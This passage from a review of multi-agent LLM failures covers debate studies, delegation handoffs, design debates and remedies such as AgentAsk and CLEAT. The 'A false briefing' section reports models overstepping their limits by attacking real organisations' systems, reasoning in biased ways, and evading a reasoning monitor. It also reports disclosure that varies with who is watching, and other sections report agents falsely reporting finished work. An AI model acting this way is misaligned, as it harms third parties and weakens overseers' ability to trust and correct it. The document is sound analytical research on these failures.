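Here *pₒ* is the share of traces on which they agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A high kappa shows that different people can apply a definition the same way, but they could agree perfectly about a label that has nothing to do with why the run failed.

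### Failures in seven agent frameworks

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the best-known taxonomy of multi-agent failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected about 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. In two, MetaGPT and ChatDev, the agents play roles in a software company, such as programmer and tester. The frameworks date from 2023 to 2025 and ran on models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama.

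From a close reading of 150 traces, the researchers derived 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, and a language model then applied the labels on a larger scale. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3 per cent of the failures:

| Failure mode | Share of all labelled failures (%) |
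|---|---|
| Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2 |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4 |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8 |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| Withholding information | 0.8 |

Only three of these six modes directly concern grounding, and together they account for less than a tenth of the failure labels. One run can have several labels. The labels don't show how often an agent needed to ask a question and didn't. Tests with deliberately damaged instructions, such as AM-Bench, can measure that.

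The figure for withheld information is probably too low, because an annotator has to notice something that nobody mentioned. In HiddenBench, unshared facts explained most of the groups' failures, but a reader who didn't know the agents' private facts would see a group settling on a sensible choice.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to runs of newer models. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, was the label that best separated failed runs from successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a team that approves a wrong final answer has failed. The overall shares listed for these runs are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so they aren't independent confirmation.

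Another team might also have chosen different categories. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) concede this in *Beyond the Leaderboard* about their own taxonomy, which combines the categories of 27 papers. They find it reassuring that several of those papers arrived at similar distinctions independently, but a taxonomy built from the papers' categories was bound to resemble them. Some failures also don't fit any one label. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint while seeking consensus, a failure that matched no single entry in the 14-mode list.

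### Debates that end in a wrong answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at debate in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Three, five or seven agents answered the same question independently, and each rated its confidence from 0 to 100. In later rounds, each agent saw the others' previous answers, confidence and explanations, and could change its own answer. The debate ended when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose an answer. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. The agents were open models, mostly small, with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

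Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano summarised and labelled these failed debates. Its labels had an F1 of 0.91 for the broad categories on a sample of 200 that three people also labelled.

| Type of failure | Share of failed debates (%) |
|---|---|
| Recovery: the group did not correct an error, or lost a correction | 94.9 |
| Consensus: the group agreed too early or decided badly | 83.4 |
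| Coordination: the moderator, roles or procedure made things worse | 53.0 |
| Evidence: agents missed, misread or invented evidence | 44.5 |
| Reasoning: agents misread the question or reasoned badly | 43.3 |
| Communication: agents did not exchange or challenge ideas well | 14.2 |

Most debates had several labels, and 79 per cent had both of the two most common, consensus failure and recovery failure. These two labels are also close in meaning. An answer that drifts from round to round counts as a consensus failure if it makes the group's agreement unstable, and as a recovery failure if it pulls the agents away from a correction.

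Only 98 debates, or 3 per cent, were labelled as showing agents who interpreted the question or its terms differently. All the agents had the same question, so they had less to misunderstand than two agents with separate tasks. GPT-5.4-nano may have missed some cases, since even the best models in *Illusion of Alignment* found few of the hidden disagreements when they only read a dialogue. Still, the main problem in these debates seems to have been how the agents judged claims they understood. Many groups did reach common ground in Stalnaker's sense, but it included a wrong answer.

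The 94.9 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because a debate continues past the first round only if the agents have not yet agreed. If it then ends with a wrong answer, the group has almost by definition failed to recover. The instructions for GPT-5.4-nano also listed recovery failures among the failures to focus on, and included "premature consensus" and "failed recovery" as sample labels.

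In Pitre and colleagues' counts, successful debates differed from failed ones much more in whether agents recovered from mistakes than in whether they made them. They had the model look for errors in 500 debates that ended with a correct answer, and it found at least one in 91.2 per cent of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent. Recovery failures appeared in 37 per cent of the successful debates and 94 per cent of the failed ones. The gap was proportionally larger for persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a flawed interpretation after someone has offered a better one. This appeared in 8 per cent of the successful debates and 60 per cent of the failed ones.

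The first half of that conclusion is sound, since groups clearly can make mistakes and still get the right answer, but the second half is less well supported. The model that labelled the original debates knew which ones had failed and was asked to explain why, but it didn't know how the successful ones had ended. In a separate sample of 304 debates, half of them correct, another model labelled every debate without knowing the outcome. It found premature consensus in 134 and failed recovery in 136, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. This sample used somewhat different definitions and paired debates on the same question, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But some of the original gap may have arisen because the first model knew which debates had failed.

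### Why trouble starts when agents see each other's answers

Errors were most frequent in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. In the first round, they mostly made individual mistakes, such as misreading the question. In the second round, individual mistakes became less common and consensus errors increased.

Suppose two of three agents give the same wrong answer. The third now has some reason to doubt its own, and if it switches without checking the evidence, all three agree. The answer then looks better supported, although no agent has added any support for it. Pitre and colleagues found that agents treated agreement itself as evidence in this way in 33 per cent of failed debates. In another 18 per cent, an early answer or a dominant advocate set the group's direction and the group never changed it. The third agent's error differs from overconfident uptake,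 because it may have understood the others perfectly but lacked evidence that they were right.

The agents' stated confidence was little help in telling wrong debates from correct ones. It rose by about 10 points during debates that ended with a wrong answer and about 6 points during those that ended with a correct one. By the final round, it averaged 89 in the wrong debates and 93 in the correct ones.

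The design of the debates partly explains when agents followed one another. Agents can't do so before they have seen each other's answers, and every failed debate in the collection had a second round, while fewer had a third or fourth. Groups that agreed immediately were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for longer debates. This doesn't show that talking did harm, because groups probably agreed immediately on the easier questions.

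### How groups lose correct minority answers

The researchers also compared the agents' first answers with the group's final one, which doesn't require anyone to judge what went wrong. The initial majority was wrong in 61 per cent of debates, and about a third of these groups later found the right answer. When the initial majority was right, the group abandoned the correct answer only 9 per cent of the time. The proportion of correct answers therefore rose from 39 to 56 per cent during the debates.

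Many of these recoveries were on medical questions, where the initial majority answer was right only 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would do better, so some first answers were probably missing or misread. The true improvement may therefore be smaller.

When only a minority of agents began with the right answer, they usually lost the debate. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of all debates, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

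| Agents in the group | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority overruled | Share of correct minorities that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 41 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 14.7 | 22 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 17.7 | 12 |

About a fifth of debates had a correct minority, whatever the group size, but larger groups were much more likely to overrule it. The larger groups also included different models and did not attempt all the same tasks, but groups of seven still overruled more correct minorities than groups of three on the same questions.

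An agent can reasonably give way to a majority. If a question has two possible answers and each agent independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5^*m* to 1, where *m* is the size of its lead. A majority of two to one is right 60 per cent of the time and a majority of six to one 88 per cent, so a lone dissenter among seven should usually concede.

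This calculation fails if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If six agents share a misconception, their six votes provide little more evidence than one. After the first round, each agent has seen the others' answers, so the answers are no longer independent and the vote count reflects the agents' influence on one another as well as the evidence.

Whether groups followed a correct minority also depended on the kind of question. In the ethics debates, they overruled a correct minority 29 per cent of the time and followed one only 2 per cent of the time. In HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several sources, the figures were 12 and 10 per cent. A dissenter can often settle a factual question by pointing to a passage, which is harder to do for a moral judgement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports that peer criticism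 also suppressed a correct minority view in forecasting.

### Testing whether a model tracks what another agent knows

In *ToMAS* (2026), Ishfaq and Melo turned some recorded failures into test questions. They took traces that Cemri and colleagues had labelled as misalignment between agents and looked for cases where one agent had failed to consider what another knew, believed or needed. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning about other minds theory of mind. Each test item is a conversation cut off before the mistake, with questions about what the other agent knew or needed, what the first agent should do next, or both.

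In one record, a supervisor agent gives account passwords to an agent that operates Spotify, but that agent needs an access token. In another, a programmer agent writes a daily schedule with a full clock time in a field that accepts only an hour from 0 to 23. A tester agent then tests the schedule without addressing the programmer's mistaken belief about the format.

A trace qualified only if it showed what one agent knew or needed, showed another agent acting without regard to this, and contained enough evidence to identify a better action. It also had to allow a clear question and answer. Of the 242 traces that Ishfaq and Melo examined in full, 39 qualified, and 28 of those came from MetaGPT running on GPT-4o.

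Of the 423 misalignment traces in their initial pool, they first excluded 258 that came from mathematics tasks in which an assistant worked with a program that only ran its code. In these tasks there was no second agent whose knowledge the assistant could have misjudged. So a label of "inter-agent misalignment" often doesn't mean that two agents misunderstood each other.

In a pilot, the two researchers agreed on 17 of 18 traces, for a kappa of 0.92. Eight of the 18 were the mathematics cases, which were easy to classify. They agreed on nine of the other ten, which gives a kappa of about 0.84 by the same formula.

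Ishfaq and Melo also tried training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 items, but with settings that barely changed it. The trained and untrained versions gave identical answers to 28 new questions, so the trial can't show whether such training works. They write that a conclusive study would need training that actually changes the model, test questions from the same kind of task, and scoring based on meaning instead of the word overlap they used. To show that real failures make better training material, it would also need a comparison with invented questions of equal difficulty.

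### Failures when agents hold private files

Agents in a debate all answer the same question, and none has to rely on another's work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to delegation. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own files and credentials, which the others couldn't see. The researchers could catch false statements that looked plausible in the conversation by comparing what an agent told its partners with a log of what it had done.

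Agents often failed to find out what the others had. They could look up their partners in a directory, but whether they contacted anyone depended mainly on whether the task named the documents a partner held. In one legal task, an agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report "because not provided". It had never contacted the agent that had the report.

Other agents submitted their work before their partners had replied, or asked their partners to analyse facts that only the asking agent had. Some partners noticed the mistake. One replied that it did not have the contract and that the contract was probably on the other agent's machine. Others answered from assumptions without saying that they lacked the facts. Successful agents were more careful, and one confirmed the exact terms it was about to file so that both copies would match.

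The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check a partner's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. Agents in the coding experiments likewise accepted false reports of finished work. But an agent can't open a file that only its partner can read, so it would help to know how often agents could have checked. Shekkizhar and colleagues also designed their scenarios to expose failures, so the runs show which problems occur with recent models but not how common those problems are in ordinary use.

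### Telling sequence from cause

A trace shows which problem came first, but that problem did not necessarily cause the failure. In the debates, agents who had agreed too early later ignored a tool's result 11.6 per cent of the time, 2.8 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. Agreeing might have made them stop looking for evidence, or a confusing question might have caused both problems. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not establish causes.

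Finding a cause requires changing something and running the system again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents software that goes back to one step of a failed run, has the model produce that step again, and measures how the outcomes shift. Because a model's output varies by chance, a single rerun that succeeds proves little. Applied to a debate, this approach could restart the second round many times, with the other agents' answers visible in half the reruns and hidden in the rest. If *S* is the proportion of reruns that end correctly, the effect of seeing those answers is

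*S*(visible) − *S*(hidden).

A negative result would show that the exchange itself did harm, which no count of labels can establish.

Pitre and colleagues compared system designs by running the same questions through set-ups that differed in one respect. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that required combining several facts. Many of the groups evidently failed because they lacked facts, which checking one another's meaning would not have supplied. Increasing the group from three to seven agents, giving the agents roles, or adding a supervisor did not reliably reduce failures. The comparisons did not test a rule requiring agents to check a dissenting answer before dropping it, so they do not show how many of the lost minority answers such a rule would save.

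## Delegation in deployed systems

The agents in those debates were equals answering the same question, but commercial products more often put one agent in charge. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans the research and writes each subagent a brief, a short description of its part of the task. Each subagent works in its own context (the text a model has in front of it), so it usually sees the brief but not the user's conversation. It searches, reads and judges what matters, then returns a summary. The lead agent combines the summaries into an answer without seeing most of what the subagents read.

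This separation lets several subagents together read far more than would fit in one context. Anthropic recommends the design for tasks that split into many parallel parts. Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* advertises a similar arrangement for programming, in which Devin divides a large task among parallel agents, manages them and reports back.

Anthropic's lead agents at first gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and the subagents repeated each other's searches and left gaps. The engineers had more success with briefs that gave an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and limits on the task. Lecture slides from UT Austin contrast a request to "be thorough" with one that specifies the question, the permitted sources, the number of claims to return and when to stop. According to the slides, a role name such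 as "researcher" doesn't specify what success looks like or what the subagent should leave alone.

A colleague given such a short brief could ask which shortage and for whom, but a subagent that can only send back its result cannot. A constraint missing from the brief is also harder to spot than duplicated searches, which show up in a log.

### Where a constraint can disappear

Suppose a manager at an electronics company asks an orchestrator to get quotes from three suppliers for replacement batteries that cost less than €40 each. The manager adds that the suppliers must not learn the company's name, because the company has not yet announced a recall.

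In the first handoff, the orchestrator sends the subagent this brief: "Get quotes from three battery suppliers at under €40 each. Return supplier, price and delivery time." The orchestrator has left out the secrecy requirement, but the brief looks complete, so the subagent has no reason to ask whether anything is missing. The subagent emails the suppliers and signs with the company's name, as a buyer normally would. One supplier offers €36 if the company reserves 5,000 batteries by Friday, and the subagent agrees to secure the price.

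The second handoff is the subagent's summary, which lists three suppliers with their prices and delivery times, as instructed. It omits the emails and the reservation because the requested format had no place for them. The orchestrator finds that all the prices are below €40 and reports to the manager that the task is done.

| | Knows that the name was secret | Knows what the suppliers received |
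|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | No |
| Orchestrator | Yes | No |
| Subagent | No | Yes |

Noticing the breach requires both pieces of information, and nobody has both. If the orchestrator asked whether the subagent had met all the requirements it was given, the subagent could truthfully say yes. To find the breach, the orchestrator would have to ask specifically about the company's name or read the emails.

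The example is invented, but the agents in AM-Bench also usually proceeded when a constraint was missing. The meaning can also change with each further handoff.

### The argument for a single agent

In June 2025, Cognition, the company that makes Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents", which argues against this kind of design. In *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, Floyd quotes its conclusion that collaborating agents in 2025 produced only "fragile systems", because decisions were too dispersed and agents could not share context thoroughly enough.

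Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, explained the reasoning in jxnl.co's 2025 interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*. Suppose an orchestrator splits the job of copying Flappy Bird, a simple mobile game, between two subagents, with one building the background and the other drawing the bird. The first may produce a background that looks like a Mario game, and the second a bird from a different game, because each receives only the orchestrator's instructions.

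Yan recommends giving every subagent the full history, including the files the orchestrator opened and the answers the user gave, but doesn't think this is enough. Agents working in parallel still have to decide things that nobody specified, such as code style, without seeing each other's choices. They could all have identical information about the task and still have no common ground about these decisions.

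Yan therefore prefers agents that work one after another, each with a full record of what came before. On long tasks, the record eventually becomes too long for the model to process, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it. An agent that continues from this summary no longer has the full context and can lose a constraint, much as the battery subagent did.

The two companies disagreed less than Cognition's title suggests. Anthropic's post also advised against using several agents when they all need the same context or their parts of the task depend heavily on each other, citing most coding tasks as an example. Its engineers wrote that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating" in real time. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, compared the two posts and concluded that reading is easier to divide than writing. Two subagents that read the same article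 waste some money, but if they write incompatible versions of the same function, somebody has to repair the program. Yan made a similar point about coding products that restrict subagents to reading, but warned that these subagents can still return conflicting findings, which the main agent must resolve without having seen the evidence.

Cognition later revised its advice, announcing in April 2026 that it had built some multi-agent processes into Devin (Cognition, 2026). A summary on its blog says that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time changes the code. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), one such process pairs a coding agent with a separate reviewer, and another lets a small, fast model consult a larger one. Cognition also lets Devin delegate to a team of other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, which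 is closer to what Yan had warned about. In November it launched Devin Bots, which can oversee a software project for days or weeks (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*).

In a later post about long-running Claude agents, Anthropic describes a more ambitious approach, in which a team of agents is given a high-level objective and works with only occasional oversight. But it recommends this for well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria, such as rewriting old scientific software in a modern language, where the agents can compare their results with the original program.

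These companies' accounts of their own products are good evidence of what developers found workable, but they don't measure how often agents misunderstood one another. The controlled coding experiments support Yan's original concern, since pairs of agents did much worse than one agent given both features.

### Teams of hundreds and thousands

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced discoveries by teams of agents far larger than any in the experiments. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI divided its agents into groups, and each agent could communicate only with others in its group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

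The researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that the equations always behave well and others tried to prove that they sometimes don't. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on in new prompts. The successful group received such guidance. The groups therefore exchanged ideas through summaries that the researchers arranged.

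Work on the problem took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. If the 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent about 270, or three an hour. The agents produced roughly 48,000 tokens of output per message, which suggests that they spent most of their effort working rather than talking. OpenAI doesn't describe what the messages contained or how often agents questioned or corrected each other. It also gives no baseline for an agent working alone, so we can't tell how much the messages helped. The result shows that a huge team of agents can solve a famous problem, but not how well the agents understood each other, since a team can succeed despite many misunderstandings.

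*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers prompted the other team, about 950 Claude agents, to search a massive DNA database. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the agents found an enzyme system resembling the one behind modern gene editing, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Its function was still unknown. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), a biologist who had worked on a similar unpublished finding suggests that people probably guided the search more than Anthropic implied. If so, the agents had less to coordinate among themselves.

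A search is also easier to divide among agents than a programming task. If each agent searches a different part of a database, an agent that misreads its instructions mostly wastes its own share of the work.

### When a machine can check the result

OpenAI spent another 17 hours having GPT-6 Astra translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean checks only the proof, regardless of how confused the conversation behind it was, so misunderstandings among the 10,000 agents could waste time and money but couldn't make a false proof pass. The waste may be considerable. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

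Automatic checking may help explain where agents have done best. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have come from fields where results can be verified relatively quickly.

A checker still needs a precise statement of what to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, had published exact versions of the question, so the agents had little room to misread it. Most people who delegate a task haven't specified it so exactly. If someone formalises the wrong statement, the checker will confirm a correct proof that doesn't answer the intended question. Software tests have a similar weakness, because they cover only what someone thought to test.

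Checking the result also reveals little about how the agents got it. An automatic check of the battery quotes would confirm that there were three suppliers and that every price was below €40. It would miss the disclosure and the reservation unless somebody had arranged to record and check the emails. Automatic checks remove much of the need for agents to persuade each other that a result is correct, but the agents still need to understand what the user wants and what they may do to get it.

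### A false briefing

The brief an agent receives can be false as well as incomplete. In a series of cybersecurity tests built by an outside company, Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four incidents, covering seven runs, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

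Although each run involved only one agent, the failure resembles one in a chain of handoffs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The models received the mistake as a plain statement in their instructions, much as the booking agents received the travel planner's guess about Springfield as a fact.

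In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. It pointed out that such tests often include realistic details, so these details are not clear evidence that a target is real. The prompts also set no limits on which systems the models could attack, and Anthropic thought clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. This account resembles an unrepaired misunderstanding, in which the sender has a false belief, the receiver accepts it, and nobody corrects either of them.

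Two months later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew part of that account because it concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. It now called the conduct misaligned and identified two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

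The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1 per cent of cases. This comparison is not conclusive on its own, because the copies hadn't read the false briefing, which gave the original model some reason to explain the signs away.

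Other experiments are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before. If a false belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have changed the behaviour.

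The model did respond to an unambiguous correction. When the researchers added a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When reminded that only the named systems were in scope, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier.

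Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion helps reconcile the two readings, because people should need stronger evidence of understanding when a mistake would do more harm. In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was going ahead. Even a small chance of attacking a stranger's computers is a good reason to stop and check. The model came to be dealing with real systems through a misunderstanding, but it was reckless to carry on after it had reason to doubt the briefing.

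Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour was closer to an ordinary misunderstanding. The model recognised that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model proceeded much less often. A question about scope might have prevented the attack, but nobody was available to answer during the runs. Anthropic still regards the behaviour as reckless because the model rarely tested its assumption.

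Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it relied heavily on language models to classify what its models wrote. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate separately. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

### Consequences for the person who delegates

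The experiment with reminders shows that a limit given to an agent at the start of a long task can lose its effect within a few steps, even if it stays in the agent's context. The orchestrator may also leave the limit out of a brief.

Limits and plans can also become outdated. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study of two teams and the researchers' own shared workspace at Microsoft, and argues that written goals and plans often remain after their significance has changed. If the electronics company announces its recall on Wednesday, an agent that relies on Monday's plan may keep hiding the company's name unnecessarily. Storing more context won't necessarily solve this, since an agent can retrieve the plan without learning that it no longer applies. The researchers have not yet tested the framework they offer for thinking about such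 problems.

An agent can also make agreements on behalf of someone who doesn't know about them. The battery supplier has an email accepting its terms, and may already have set aside 5,000 batteries. The supplier and the subagent now share common ground that the manager knows nothing about. The company may or may not be legally required to honour the reservation, but it will at least have to deal with a supplier who thinks it has a deal. Yan's list of skills that agents lacked in 2025 includes recognising when a decision is beyond their authority and they should consult a person, which they often failed to do.

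The final report may not show any of this. If two subagents disagree about whether a battery fits the product, the orchestrator can present one answer without mentioning the other. Devin states how confident it is in its plans so that users know when to pay attention, but this helps only if the confidence is well founded. In the debates, agents were on average almost as confident in wrong final answers as in correct ones.

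Reading an agent's reasoning is only a partial safeguard. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. An orchestrator that receives only a summary has even less information. An agent's disclosures may also depend on who it expects to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

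People can inspect the work themselves, but this uses some of the time that delegation was supposed to save. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes a developer with four subagents revising one program. The subagents' results arrived out of order, and the session became harder to follow than the code.

When something goes wrong, it may be hard to say who is responsible. The manager stated the secrecy requirement, the orchestrator left it out of the brief, the subagent followed the brief, and the product's developer decided how much a summary should contain. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic listed checks that both it and its partner could have made, but approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic could reconstruct events because it had the transcripts, though its first search of about 141,000 runs missed one incident. A customer who receives only the final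 report can't reconstruct them. To find where the secrecy requirement was lost, the manager would need the original request, the brief, a record of what the subagent did, and the summary it returned. If the orchestrator and the subagent belong to different companies, no single party may have all four.

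## Training and design changes meant to improve grounding

Whether a remedy works is evidence about what caused the failure. In the maze game, an opening message from o3 helped weak pairs, which suggests that much of their trouble came from a poor start. In the negotiation game, revealing each agent's projects did little to stop broken agreements, so missing information can't have been their main cause. Such inferences are weaker when a remedy changes several things at once, as most remedies for agents do.

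### A questioner at every handoff

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAsk*, began by auditing 824 logs from multi-agent runs. Several annotators labelled each message that one agent passed to another, and they agreed well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84). They sorted the errors into four types. The last column of the table comes from later tests of the remedy and gives the share of its questions that needed no follow-up.

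| Type of error | What goes wrong at the handoff | Share of errors in the audit (%) | Settled with one question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | The message contains a wrong fact, value or structure, which later agents reuse | 36.8 | 75.4 |
| Data gap | The message omits a detail such as a unit or a condition | 29.1 | 82.5 |
| Referential drift | The agents use the same word for different things, or different words for the same thing | 27.3 | 58.3 |
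| Capability gap | The work goes to an agent that is unsuited to it | 6.8 | 49.5 |

The audit's shares for the four types add up to 100 per cent, so they don't show how many failures had some other cause, although Lin and colleagues write that these types account for most failures. The types also overlap. The missing time zone in "Schedule it for 2 PM" is both a data gap and referential drift, since the two agents use "2 PM" for different times.

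Signal corruption, the most common type of error, can occur without any misunderstanding, as it did when the coding agents falsely reported that they had finished their work. Data gaps and referential drift are closer to failures of grounding, and together make up 56 per cent of the errors.

AgentAsk is a small model, built on Qwen-3-4B, that reads each message on its way from one agent to the next. It sees the user's question or the current subtask, the message, the identity of the two agents and some recent context. It then decides whether to ask anything, which of the two agents to ask, and what to ask. The aim is to

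maximise *E*[*U*] subject to *E*[*C*] ≤ *B*,

where *U* is success on the task, *C* is the cost of the questions in text and time, and *B* is a budget.

AgentAsk first learned to imitate the decisions that a stronger model made about logged handoffs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the consequences of its own decisions. At each handoff it received

*r* = *αe* − *λ* max(*c* − 1, 0) + *f*.

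Here *e* is 1 if AgentAsk asked a question and no further question was necessary, −1 if it asked and another was necessary, and 0 if it did not ask. The count *c* of recent questions lowers the reward for frequent asking, *f* is a bonus for output in the right format, and *α* and *λ* are weights. AgentAsk received a further reward at the end of the task if the final answer was correct, and this reward counted for more as training went on. Because *e* was 0 whenever AgentAsk did not ask, even if the message contained an error, a missed error could lower the reward only by affecting the final answer.

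The researchers added AgentAsk to four existing frameworks, whose agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and tested it on five sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. For comparison, they tried other models as the questioner. The table covers the three frameworks for which they reported every version.

| Questioner | Average gain in score (points) | Extra cost (%) | Extra time (%) |
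|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4–4.7 | 18–44 | 21–40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8–1.1 | 14–19 | 14–23 |
| Qwen-3-4B after imitation only | 0.3–0.5 | 5–6 | 4–6 |
| AgentAsk (Qwen-3-4B after both stages) | 3.3–3.5 | 3–10 | 3–19 |

With its own small model asking the questions, AgentAsk gained about 3.4 percentage points on average. That is a good result for a model that size, since it added less than 10 per cent to the cost, though the added delay was sometimes higher. The paper's summary reports gains of up to 4.69 per cent for less than 10 per cent extra cost and delay, but the 4.69 is an average gain in percentage points with GPT-5 asking the questions, at a much higher cost.

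It is less clear what the gain implies about the cause of the failures. A second model that reads every message can catch mistakes as well as misunderstandings, and a question such as "Shouldn't this be in minutes?" contains the correction. This may be why GPT-5 helped about four times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which was no more capable than the agents it questioned. Reinforcement learning clearly helped too, since the same small model gained very little from imitation alone. But it could have taught AgentAsk to choose better moments to ask, to put better hints into its questions, or both. To separate these effects, one could let AgentAsk choose when to ask but allow it to say only "Please check this message".

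### How much a question is worth

AgentAsk rewards questions that need no follow-up. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the AM-Bench researchers) measures a question's value more directly, by how much better the agent does if it asks than if it carries on without asking. In the paper's example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the agent something about the user but wouldn't help it choose, while asking when the user has to arrive might settle the choice.

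If *s* is the conversation so far and *z* is a topic the agent could ask about, the value of the question is

*g*(*s*, *z*) = *Q*(*s*, *z*) − *V*(*s*).

*Q* is the agent's expected score if it asks about *z* first, and *V* is its expected score if it continues, which may include asking questions of its own. To estimate the difference, CLEAT starts many runs from the same point with the same hidden user goal. It makes the agent ask about *z* in some runs, lets it continue in the others, and compares the average scores.

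This comparison, unlike the one in PersonaCUABench, isn't distorted if agents ask more often about harder requests. It also includes the harm done by a misleading answer. A separate controller model learns from these comparisons to predict *g*. During a real conversation, it asks about the topic with the highest predicted *g*, if that is above zero.

The value of a question also depends on the agent's ability to use the answer, so that value changes as the agent learns. CLEAT therefore trains the agent and the controller together and keeps collecting new comparisons. When the researchers stopped updating the controller after its first round of training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tried.

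With Qwen3-4B as the agent, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7 per cent, compared with 50.5 for the best alternative and 26.7 for the untrained model. Some of the other leads were small. In a telecoms customer-service test it scored 24.9 per cent and the runner-up 24.2, a difference that could easily be chance.

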